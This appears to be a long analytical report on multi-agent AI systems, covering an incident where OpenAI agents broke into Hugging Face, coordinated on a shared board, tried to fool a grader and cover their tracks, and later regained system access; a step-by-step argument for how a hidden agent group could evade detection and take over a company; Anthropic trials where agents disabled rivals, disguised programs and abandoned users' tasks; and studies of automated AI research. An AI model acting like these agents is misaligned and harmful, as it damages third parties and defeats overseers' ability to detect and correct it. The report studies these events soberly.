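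The agents kept cooperating after they lost their coordinators. On 13 July another agent took on a coordinating role and introduced digital signatures, which let agents prove who had written a message. By the end of the day 19 agents had published signing keys and 429 messages carried signatures. But the group could not replace the agents it had lost. The agents had taken over some outside computing resources, which they used for internet access and handling files. Neither the investigators nor OpenAI describes them using those resources to run more copies of the model.

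### Limits of the investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They were not paid but accepted about $400,000 worth of model use for the analysis. OpenAI agreed to seven questions and set the dates. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked them to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

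OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators say that, apart from cases they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside researchers in future affected some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

Their record of events is probably close to complete. The transcripts they had on their first two visits covered only about 30 per cent of the activity related to the attack. On the third visit they received a much larger set. They traced 100 random messages to their authors and estimated from this that the set covered a little over 90 per cent of activity on the board.

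The interpretation of the transcripts is less certain. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. The investigators checked samples by hand and found errors, including a draft chart that left out a large amount of data. They also found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated those agents were. This bias is less likely to affect message counts and run end times than accounts of the agents' motives or how well they worked together.

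The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison between linked and unlinked agents. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. But they say they don't know how difficult some of these milestones were, or how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. To find out, someone would have to run the same model on the same tasks, with the same total budget, both with and without a shared board. The investigators could not do this because OpenAI had withdrawn the research model.

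### Cotra's argument and the replies

After the investigation, Cotra went further than the joint findings, writing in a personal assessment that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the earlier cases, a single agent might edit a test so its code would pass. In July, more than a thousand agents worked on projects that outlasted any one agent's run, and they tried to cover their tracks.

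Another increase of that size in the agents' scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could, she argued, lead them to maintain a lasting covert group inside an AI company. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents establish a hidden group that runs on the company's computers.
2. The group interferes with the systems that should detect and remove it.
3. The company keeps supplying computing power and training more capable models, which the group draws in and tries to align with its own interests.
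4. The company hands over more of its work to AI, until the group controls its operations and the development of future models.
5. By then governments and armed forces may depend on the same systems, so the group could seize power.

Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step, establishing the hidden group, within six months. Her forecast does not extend to takeover, though some readers took it that way and objected that most of the imaginable means, such as engineered diseases or robot armies, would not be available by then.

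Some evidence supports the third step. After 13 July, a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the signing method. OpenAI also reports that on 19 July, agents running a different internal model regained access to part of the company's systems by using material the earlier agents had left behind. So one group's work can pass to another model even if nobody planned it.

There is less evidence for the first two steps. The agents wrote openly on a board that OpenAI's staff could have read, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents intended to hide from people. Cotra replies that the agents were trying to fool an automatic grader, and could easily have been more secretive if they had been worried about human investigators. That may be true, but the incident did not test whether they could.

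Her "50%" is also hard to assess, because distance to takeover has no agreed unit. She compares the cheating of six months earlier with the events of July and asks what would follow from another jump as large. The next jump could be smaller, especially if companies now train against this behaviour. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. In its preliminary tests, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that customers' versions use. The company ran these tests itself, on the same kind of task, so they are weak evidence of how agents would behave in a new situation.

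Others think "rogue" is the wrong word. One reader suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information had become useful ways to do so. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported a similar view from Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack. He thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The article added that the models might not have considered their actions cheating. The transcripts contradict that suggestion, since agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. The rest of this explanation fits the evidence well, but it isn't very reassuring, because breaking into a company to pass a test is still a break-in.

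Another suggestion was to test such agents on machines with no internet connection. OpenAI's test machines had no direct connection, but the agents reached the internet through the package service. Cutting off shared services as well would have blocked that route, but it would also have ruled out tasks that depend on them.

The group's failure is stronger evidence against an imminent takeover. By 13 July, hundreds of agents had not found the general method they were looking for, and they had spent days on a check that did not exist. A group that can direct hundreds of agents but can't discover that its main problem doesn't exist seems unlikely to be able to run an AI company in secret. However, it did serious damage to Hugging Face without achieving its own goal.

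Neither account describes an agent improving its own model. The agents wrote better tools and found better ways to organise, but their models' weights stayed the same. This is evidence against a runaway process in which the agents make themselves more capable, but it is weaker evidence against Cotra's argument, in which people train the better models and the hidden group recruits them. Sceptics see the agents' dependence on people as a reason the process would stop, while Cotra expects people to keep supplying what the group needs because they don't know it exists. So the disagreement is largely about whether a company would find such a group before its next models joined it.

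## Why agent exchanges often stall

The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept a joint project going for days, but most other observed groups got much less done. Agents on Moltbook rarely answered one another, agents with real tools waited for people to direct them, and teams often did worse than a single agent with the same budget. Sceptics take this as evidence that exchanges among agents lose momentum on their own. Whether they are right depends on what caused each stall, because a better model or a one-line change to an instruction file could remove some of the causes.

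### Shallow exchange on Moltbook

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analysed the forum's first three and a half days, which had 6,159 active agents and 115,031 comments. It counted a direct reply to a post as depth 1, a reply to that reply as depth 2, and so on. The average depth was 1.07 and the maximum was 5, whereas Reddit threads commonly reach 10 or more once a conversation develops. On Moltbook, 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply.

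But the site was very new. By Holtz's daily counts, about 97 per cent of the posts were less than 36 hours old when he collected them, so many agents had had little time to come back. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) largely answers this objection with 40 days of data on 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. In 85.6 per cent of conversations, no reply received a reply, and 91.4 per cent of the agents that posted never returned to their own threads. The crawler missed some nested replies, so the true figures may be a little lower.

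Researchers also measured reciprocity, the share of reply links that are mutual, meaning each agent has replied to the other. The 12-day figures below come from *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026).

| Period | Accounts in the data | Mutual links | Another sign of shallow exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3.5 days | 6,159 | 19.7% | 93.5% of comments had no reply |
| First 12 days | 15,083 | about 1% | Half the accounts were active for under 2.5 minutes |
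| 40 days | 120,811 that posted | 3.3% | 85.6% of conversations were flat |

The three percentages differ partly because the studies used different methods. Price and colleagues could see only direct comments on posts, so an author who answered a commenter further down the thread didn't count as replying. Holtz included those answers, and his figure is still below 30 per cent, the bottom of the range he cites for human networks. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their 3.3 per cent with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms, but the 22 per cent refers to Twitter accounts that follow each other, not to replies.

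Unequal popularity doesn't fully explain the low reciprocity among agents on Moltbook. It could explain some of it, since a few popular accounts may receive most of the replies and can't answer everyone. To test this, Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, rearranged the links at random while keeping the number that each account sent and received. Mutual ties within groups of three accounts were rarer in the real network than in the rearranged ones.

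### Whether agents changed after reading one another

A lack of replies would matter less if agents were quietly learning from what they read. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested this by converting each post into a set of numbers that represents its meaning, so that they could measure how far apart two posts were. They took ten consecutive posts by one agent and found the average position of the three with the most votes and of the three with the fewest. They then checked where the agent's next ten posts lay:

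net progress = change in distance from the unpopular posts − change in distance from the popular posts

If an agent's posts move 0.02 further from its unpopular ones and 0.03 closer to its popular ones, its net progress is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. Across the forum, net progress centred on zero. The values looked almost the same when Li and colleagues shuffled the votes at random, so agents were not measurably adjusting their posts to win approval.

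Commenting on someone else's post did not make an agent's own posts more like it either. Li and colleagues compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting with the 20 it wrote afterwards, and the later ones were no closer to the other post than chance would predict.

This is good evidence that agents kept to their usual subjects and wording. It is weaker evidence that they kept to their usual methods, because an agent could save another agent's instructions for operating a phone and keep posting about philosophy. Li and colleagues also assume that a language model writes every post, but some accounts may have been simple scripts, which cannot adapt. The accounts that posted most changed least, which is what one would expect from scripts, but this could also be because averages over many posts vary less.

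Exchanges may also stall because agents forget earlier posts and so can't act on them. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the standard Moltbook routine as keeping no lasting memory between sessions. OpenClaw provides memory files, so an owner could remove this limit by telling the agent to use them.

### The people behind the accounts

Wiz traced Moltbook's accounts to about 17,000 owners, and at least one supposed bot was a person. Price and colleagues note that the security flaw Wiz found also implied weak or missing checks on whether a person or an agent was operating an account, so they avoid claims about who wrote what.

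The speed of the replies doesn't settle this. The median time to a post's first comment was 24 seconds in Holtz's data and 55 seconds in the 40-day data, but a script that posts the same advertisement everywhere could be that fast.

The checklist that agents regularly fetched from the site provides better evidence of human steering. In the standard setup that Zerhoudi and colleagues describe, agents fetched it every 30 minutes. The researchers used 41 archived copies to identify six changes to the site's instructions, then looked at what the agents did next. Rate limits and content filters changed behaviour at once. Advice to upvote good posts had no visible effect until it became a step in the checklist.

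Total activity also changed with the files. In early February, agents wrote 2.2 million comments in one day, about a third of all comments in the dataset. A week later they were creating up to 148,897 posts a day and fewer than 10,000 comments. A redesign of the checklist at the start of March halved daily posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute all three shifts to changed instructions. Other things were changing on the site too, but agents' gradual influence on one another would not easily explain such abrupt swings.

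This supports the sceptics' claim that people direct the activity, but it weakens their claim that agents can't sustain an exchange. The checklist's instructions were to look at the feed, perhaps comment or post, and move on. Even very capable agents would produce flat threads if they followed it. Instructions to return to their threads, test the best suggestion and report the result might have produced quite different exchanges.

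Other agents waited for people even though they had the means to work alone. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes a February 2026 study in which 20 researchers interacted with six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. Four agents ran Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts and a shared chat server, and they could edit their own operating instructions and schedule tasks for themselves.

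The agents rarely used that freedom, so although they could have closed the self-revision loop, they mostly didn't start it. They asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act autonomously, and people initiated most of the agents' actions. This was partly because scheduled tasks often failed until a software update on 10 February. But Shapira and colleagues report that, throughout the study, agents seldom set up such tasks without being told to.

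### Repetition and waste

Some exchanges continue without getting anywhere. *Agents of Chaos* describes an exchange between agents that went on for nine days. A simpler failure in the same study suggests how this can happen. An owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and the agent kept answering messages it had already answered because nobody had specified when to stop. People spent several days refining the instruction before restricting the agent to unread mail. Two agents that each treat the other's reply as a new request could continue until someone intervenes or the money runs out.

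Conversations without a task can also narrow to a few subjects. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that when two copies of the model talked freely, they tended to drift towards consciousness and the nature of their own existence. Both copies had the same weights, so neither was likely to steer the conversation back when the other drifted. This result applies to one model talking to itself without a task, and is not a reason to expect the same drift from two agents repairing a program.

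Agents still behave alike when they are given work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents began building a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents could make anything impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, though they could have warned one another. A large group of such agents may explore far fewer ideas than it has members.

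Agents that make the same choice can also clog a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to run jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a slot up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or more than 20,000 requests per job. Anyone measuring only activity would have seen enormous growth.

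Holtz found that 34.1 per cent of messages on Moltbook were exact duplicates and that seven templates made up 16.1 per cent of everything posted.

Holtz also compared random pairs of the remaining messages and found that only 0.2 per cent had more than half of their combined vocabulary in common. He concludes that agents copied templates word for word and seldom adapted them. However, this test could easily miss adaptation, such as a few agents steadily improving a shared method. If each of the roughly 85,000 different messages had one revised version among the others, a random pair would match only about once in 85,000 tries.

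### When agents fight

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents' tasks conflict. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model had four hours to convert a Python program on a shared machine, each into a different language. At the start, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 runs for each model.

All the models tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped a rival's program. Some disguised their programs as a rival's or as routine system software so that the rival's scripts would not stop them. Anthropic describes some of the code as self-replicating malware. Many runs ended when one agent locked out the rest, and in others all but one agent gave up.

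Such a conflict can escalate without either agent becoming more capable. Suppose two agents each stop the other's program once a minute. One starts checking every 30 seconds, and the other matches it. After five such rounds, both are checking about every two seconds. The machine is handling 32 times as many commands, yet each program still runs for about half the time, and neither agent is better at converting code. The loop is self-reinforcing because each increase prompts another, but it only shifts running time from one agent to the other.

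Conflict could improve agents if each contest started with the methods that won the last one. Anthropic started each episode with new copies of the model, so nothing accumulated between episodes. Even without learning, such a fight can seriously damage a machine that other people depend on.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were unresolved when time ran out. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce. The agents often removed their hostile code, left notes explaining the conflict and asked for a person to decide. The Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace, so greater ability didn't simply make the models gentler.

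In several runs, Mythos 5 agents called a truce and agreed to hold a contest for the fastest program. The agent working in the language Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then abandoned what their users had asked for, so the agents had ended the stall by making a decision that belonged to people.

### What a team costs

Agents that share a goal still have to spend effort coordinating. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In "independent" teams, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In "centralised" teams, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In "decentralised" teams, the agents debated as equals. "Hybrid" teams had a coordinator and also let the agents talk to one another. The study tested 260 combinations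 of model, task and design, giving each team the same tools and total budget as a single agent.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with a team, worst to best design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +80.8% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% to +1.7% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
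| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

The average change was −0.3 per cent, but results differed greatly between tasks. In the financial task, one agent could read company filings while another read the news and a third assessed operations, and a centralised team raised the success rate to 63.1 per cent. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

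Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This was their best-supported pattern, though results on office tasks show that it isn't a strict rule. As models improve, single agents will pass that threshold on more of today's tasks. Better models will also make harder tasks worth attempting, and a single agent may start well below the threshold on those.

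#### How much errors grow

The study's most striking figure is that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. It is easy to misread. Kim and colleagues estimated it from records of the agents' work, as a measure of the extra effort that coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that teams failed 17 times as often. Independent teams succeeded in 37.0 per cent of tasks overall and single agents in 46.6 per cent, so the ratio of failures was

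(100 − 37.0) ÷ (100 − 46.6) ≈ 1.2

The same ratio was slightly below 1 for decentralised teams, which succeeded in 47.7 per cent of tasks. The figure of 17.2 also does not support the sceptics' premise that errors pile up when agents build on one another's unchecked work, because agents in the independent teams never saw one another's work.

A test by Anthropic gives clearer evidence that groups can reason badly. Four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, and the decisive facts were split among them. With most of the models tested, groups chose correctly in 17 to 36 per cent of cases, worse than tossing a coin, though groups running Mythos 5 reached about 85 per cent. A single agent given all the facts was right almost every time. When groups failed, either the agents didn't mention what only they knew, or the others didn't give it enough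 weight.

#### Why the budget matters

In the Google study, the number of turns the agents took rose faster than the number of agents. The fitted formula is

turns = 2.72 × (agents + 0.5)^1.724

which gives about 157 turns for ten agents, against 7.2 for one agent working alone. Since the total budget was fixed, each turn had to be shorter. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents have too little left for reasoning in teams of more than three or four.

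That conclusion depends on the budget, which averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt. Many of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack ran to millions of tokens, and each new agent had its own budget. A fixed budget is right for deciding how to spend a given amount of computing power, or for studying a loop that has reached the limit of its servers. We can infer little from it about a group whose total computing power grows with each new member.

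*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes another way to avoid messages between agents, by giving one agent the skills of the whole team. The agent performed nearly as well as the team, with far fewer tokens and less delay. But once its skill library passed a certain size, it became worse at choosing the right skill, mainly because some skills were too similar to tell apart. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy helped. An agent that keeps adding to its own skills could therefore slow itself down, even if each new skill works.

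In a larger trial in 2026, Anthropic gave a team of agents more resources and a suitable task. Forty-five agents running Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and submitted them to a separate agent that decided which were new and valid. The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million.

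The team found about ten flaws per million tokens and the separate agents about three, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. The separate agents were told to search only the core of each project, and about half of the flaws the team found were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods used roughly the same number of tokens per flaw, so the team's main advantage was that it could choose where to look.

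The team kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate. Its members built tools and specialised as they went, and one might expect these improvements to speed up the work. Either they added little, or they added just enough to offset the easiest flaws running out.

### Which limits newer models have passed

Most of these studies describe particular models in particular settings. The table separates them by cause.

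| Limit | Models tested | Likely source | Have later systems passed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat threads, no adaptation | Mixed and mostly unknown models on Moltbook, early 2026 | Checklist, lack of memory, no shared goal, possibly scripts | Yes, in another setting: OpenAI's agents exchanged and used findings for days |
| Waiting for instructions | Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Model, and partly faulty software | Yes, by a research model that OpenAI had trained to persist |
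| Drift in conversation | Claude Opus 4 | No task, identical speakers | No direct retest |
| Identical choices | Claude models in 2026 | Same weights and similar prompts | No, still present in August 2026 |
| Escalating conflict | Claude models from Sonnet 4.6 to Mythos 5 | Incompatible tasks, made worse by weaker models | Largely, by Mythos 5 |
| Ignoring facts that one agent holds | The same range of Claude models | Model | Largely, by Mythos 5 |
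| Teams worse than one agent | Nine models, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Step-by-step tasks and a fixed budget | Unclear, because later trials used different tasks and budgets |

A limit of this kind can change quickly, as shared programming shows. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours. Agents running Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the code, but few were accepted, because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this problem by rarely editing one another's files. Sonnet 5 was the first model whose agents shared files and also got most of their changes accepted.

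Every group still produced a bad game. The games ran at unplayable speeds, and their controls made no sense. A better model overcame the limit on coordination, but the agents still lacked a useful grader. They could check whether the code fitted together but had no reliable way to tell whether anyone would enjoy playing the game.

The sceptics can fairly reply that Anthropic tested only its own models, mostly in short trials it designed. A truce among three copies of Mythos 5 is also weak evidence that agents from different companies would reach one. But an argument that agents will stall because they can't coordinate has to be based on results from the models that coordinate best, and several of the best-known results come from models that newer ones have surpassed.

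### Why a forum without a goal is weak evidence

Moltbook had nothing like the graders that self-revision loops depend on. It had votes, but 97.3 per cent of comments received no upvotes, and agents didn't change in response to votes on their posts. A good method therefore had little advantage over a bad one, however capable the agents were.

The agents on OpenAI's test did share a measured goal, and they kept exchanging useful findings for days. Low reciprocity on Moltbook is no reason to expect a group like this to stop communicating. But a shared goal doesn't guarantee that all the work is useful, since these agents also tried to fool a check that didn't exist.

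Li and colleagues conclude that having many agents in frequent contact is not enough to make them influence one another, which contradicts the more excited reactions to Moltbook's growth. Anyone arguing that a forum will produce runaway improvement has to identify what would select the better methods and carry them into the next round.

Forum-wide averages can also hide a small group that behaves differently. If 91.4 per cent of the 120,811 accounts that posted never went back to their own threads, more than 10,000 returned at least once. That is over eight times the number of agents that used the message board in July. A few hundred agents could sustain a productive exchange without noticeably changing the forum-wide figures.

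## Agents that help build their successors

Agents on Moltbook and on OpenAI's message board could change their notes, tools and code, but not the models they ran on. An AI company can remove that limit by having agents help train the next model. Agents write code and run experiments, the company trains a better model, and agents running on that model do the next round of research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this can count as recursive improvement without any single program rewriting itself. People, agents, automatic graders and computers can all take part, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement.

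### The stages of a research round

Building a new model involves choosing an idea, writing the code to test it, running experiments, training the model and evaluating the result. Agents are much better at some of these stages than others.

Choosing ideas still depends heavily on people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares Claude's progress to a career in which a new employee fixes a broken button that someone else reported, a more experienced one works out why a network slows down under load, and a senior one decides what the team should build next quarter. Claude is good at carrying out experiments that someone else specified but weaker at choosing goals.

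In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents have to make the choices themselves. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike the kind it was built to handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to specialised chips for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

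The two agents started with hypotheses much like the authors', but gave them up after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data. One agent set aside about 42 hours to explore several methods but settled on one after five hours. Neither agent spent half of its model budget. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Bad agent software probably didn't cause the failures, because GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly all of them on one of the questions while running in different software. But Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research like this. A company that mostly tries to improve known scores could automate a lot of its work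 with agents that can't write a publishable paper.

The same agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors. At Anthropic, too, agents have taken over coding more than other work. The company reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint there.

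Experiments take time and need chips, which agents can't produce by writing code. Ten week-long experiments take ten weeks if each depends on the result of the one before, however many agents are available. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report in which Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after companies automate research.

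Agents must also wait for the company to train the new model before they can use it. People can stop the loop at this stage by pausing training. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (the stage in which a model learns from scored attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

Evaluation is easiest when success can be measured as a number. In a trial that The Next Web describes, nine agents reached 97 per cent on a research problem with an automatic score, while two human researchers reached 23 per cent. Judging an open-ended paper is harder. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts. If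 the AI reviewer can also recognise good research, a company could use it as a grader to train models.

### More work by AI at the same pace

Suppose that a research round takes people 100 days. Agents learn to do the coding and analysis, which used to take 80 of those days. People still choose the direction and review the results, which takes 20 days, and no stage can start until the previous one has finished. The length of a round is then

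days = 20 + 80 ÷ agents' speed relative to people

| Agents' speed relative to people | Days per round | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 100 | None |
| 2 times | 60 | 1.7 times |
| 4 times | 40 | 2.5 times |
| 8 times | 30 | 3.3 times |
| 16 times | 25 | 4 times |
| Unlimited | 20 | 5 times |

Agents do 80 per cent of the tasks in every row. In the first row, the company finishes no sooner than it did when agents did none. Each doubling of the agents' speed helps less than the one before, because the 20 days of human work take up a growing share of the round. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Progress can keep speeding up only if agents start to shorten those 20 days too.

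Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic measures the automation of its AI research and development on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 per cent of the work at that level in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March. AI collaborated with people or led in more than 90 per cent of the work, and was fully autonomous in none of it.

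Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating. The figure would be too high if the models overrated AI's contribution or if the records left out conversations between people. A rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months is probably too large to be rating error alone, but it could have happened at any of the speeds in the table.

OpenAI has published more about how much its staff use agents. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work, up from less than one before June.

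The number measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, so it doesn't mean that the company has quadrupled its research staff. Spending has the same weakness, because an agent that works all night on a hopeless approach adds to both figures. By mid-August, the typical researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices customers pay. Willison noticed that most of the rise in spending had come since late July and guessed that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

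Success rates are more informative, and OpenAI says they generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a human to intervene at least once, and the results exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI had far more computing power by then than when it began counting. The company expects overall progress to lag behind these measures.

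#### The twofold threshold

Anthropic also tests whether AI has doubled the pace of progress and kept it at that level. In the example above, agents would have to work about 2.7 times as fast as people to halve the length of a round. If agents could do only half of the original work, no speed would be enough, because people would still need 50 days for the other half.

Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling caused by AI. This is hard to verify because a faster rise in test scores could also come from more chips or a person's idea, so the company has to estimate what would have happened without AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined an earlier assessment, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because people are poor at estimating how much AI helps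 them. It also objected that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

Later figures from Anthropic are larger but hardly more reliable. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Decoder reports that the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The median estimate from staff who answered another survey was a fourfold gain, which Anthropic also considers too high.

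Reaching the threshold wouldn't establish a runaway process either. A company that permanently doubled its pace would do two years' work every year, but it wouldn't keep getting faster. Research would keep accelerating only if each better model sped it up enough to produce another improvement at least as large.

### A condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to quantify this feedback. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if companies stopped adding researchers, chips and other outside inputs. Even if it could not, progress could remain very fast, because companies are adding all of these.

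The central quantity is algorithmic efficiency. If a new method needs half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Measured by the training time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2, it rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Higher efficiency allows a company to train a more capable model. That model adds to the company's research effort, which produces further gains in efficiency. Research effort here combines human work, AI work and the computing power used for experiments.

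The strength of each link is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent.

| Symbol | Link | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| a | From existing efficiency to the speed of new discoveries | Well below 1 in most industries |
| b | From research effort to the speed of new discoveries | b ÷ (1 − a) is about 1 |
| c | From AI capability to research effort | About 0.09, very uncertain |
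| d | From efficiency to AI capability | About 6.5 |

Existing efficiency affects discovery in two ways. It does so directly, because earlier ideas can make later ones easier or harder to find, and it does so through more capable AI. The acceleration sustains itself if the two effects add up to more than 1:

a + b × c × d > 1

If the sum is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls over time. Full automation therefore does not guarantee the explosion that Good predicted, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

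When a is below 1, subtracting it from both sides and dividing by 1 − a gives a version that is easier to estimate:

b ÷ (1 − a) × c × d > 1

#### Putting numbers in

The first part, b ÷ (1 − a), is the long-run return to research. If growth is steady, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.

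The calculation measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Past models suggest that 1 per cent more efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The product therefore passes 1 if each additional point raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the product to pass 1, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

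The researchers compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the actual rise in productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as the staff survey suggests, each point added about 9 per cent (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Meeting the threshold throughout would have required a roughly tenfold rise.

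This is why they find the feedback "not currently strong enough". On these figures, each extra point of capability eventually leads to about 0.6 of a further point. The gain ratio m is therefore about 0.6, and because this is below 1, the gains level off.

#### How firm is the answer?

The estimate could easily be too high, because the fourfold figure is based on people's impressions. If the true gain were twofold, each point would have added only about 4 per cent.

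The 9 per cent estimate could also be too low for the newest models, because it is an average over the whole period. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9 per cent, but the recent gain would be about 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. One sign is an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, in which Claude models from 2025 beat human researchers half the time and Mythos Preview beat them 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

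The threshold depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Estimates from other studies cited in the paper range from 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale to tenfold, depending partly on whether they count only the first phase of training. If research effort still triples each year, 2.5-fold progress would raise the threshold to about 18 per cent per point. Tenfold progress would lower it to about 7, so the same 9 per cent would be enough. Research effort may be growing faster than that, since OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. This would push the threshold back up.

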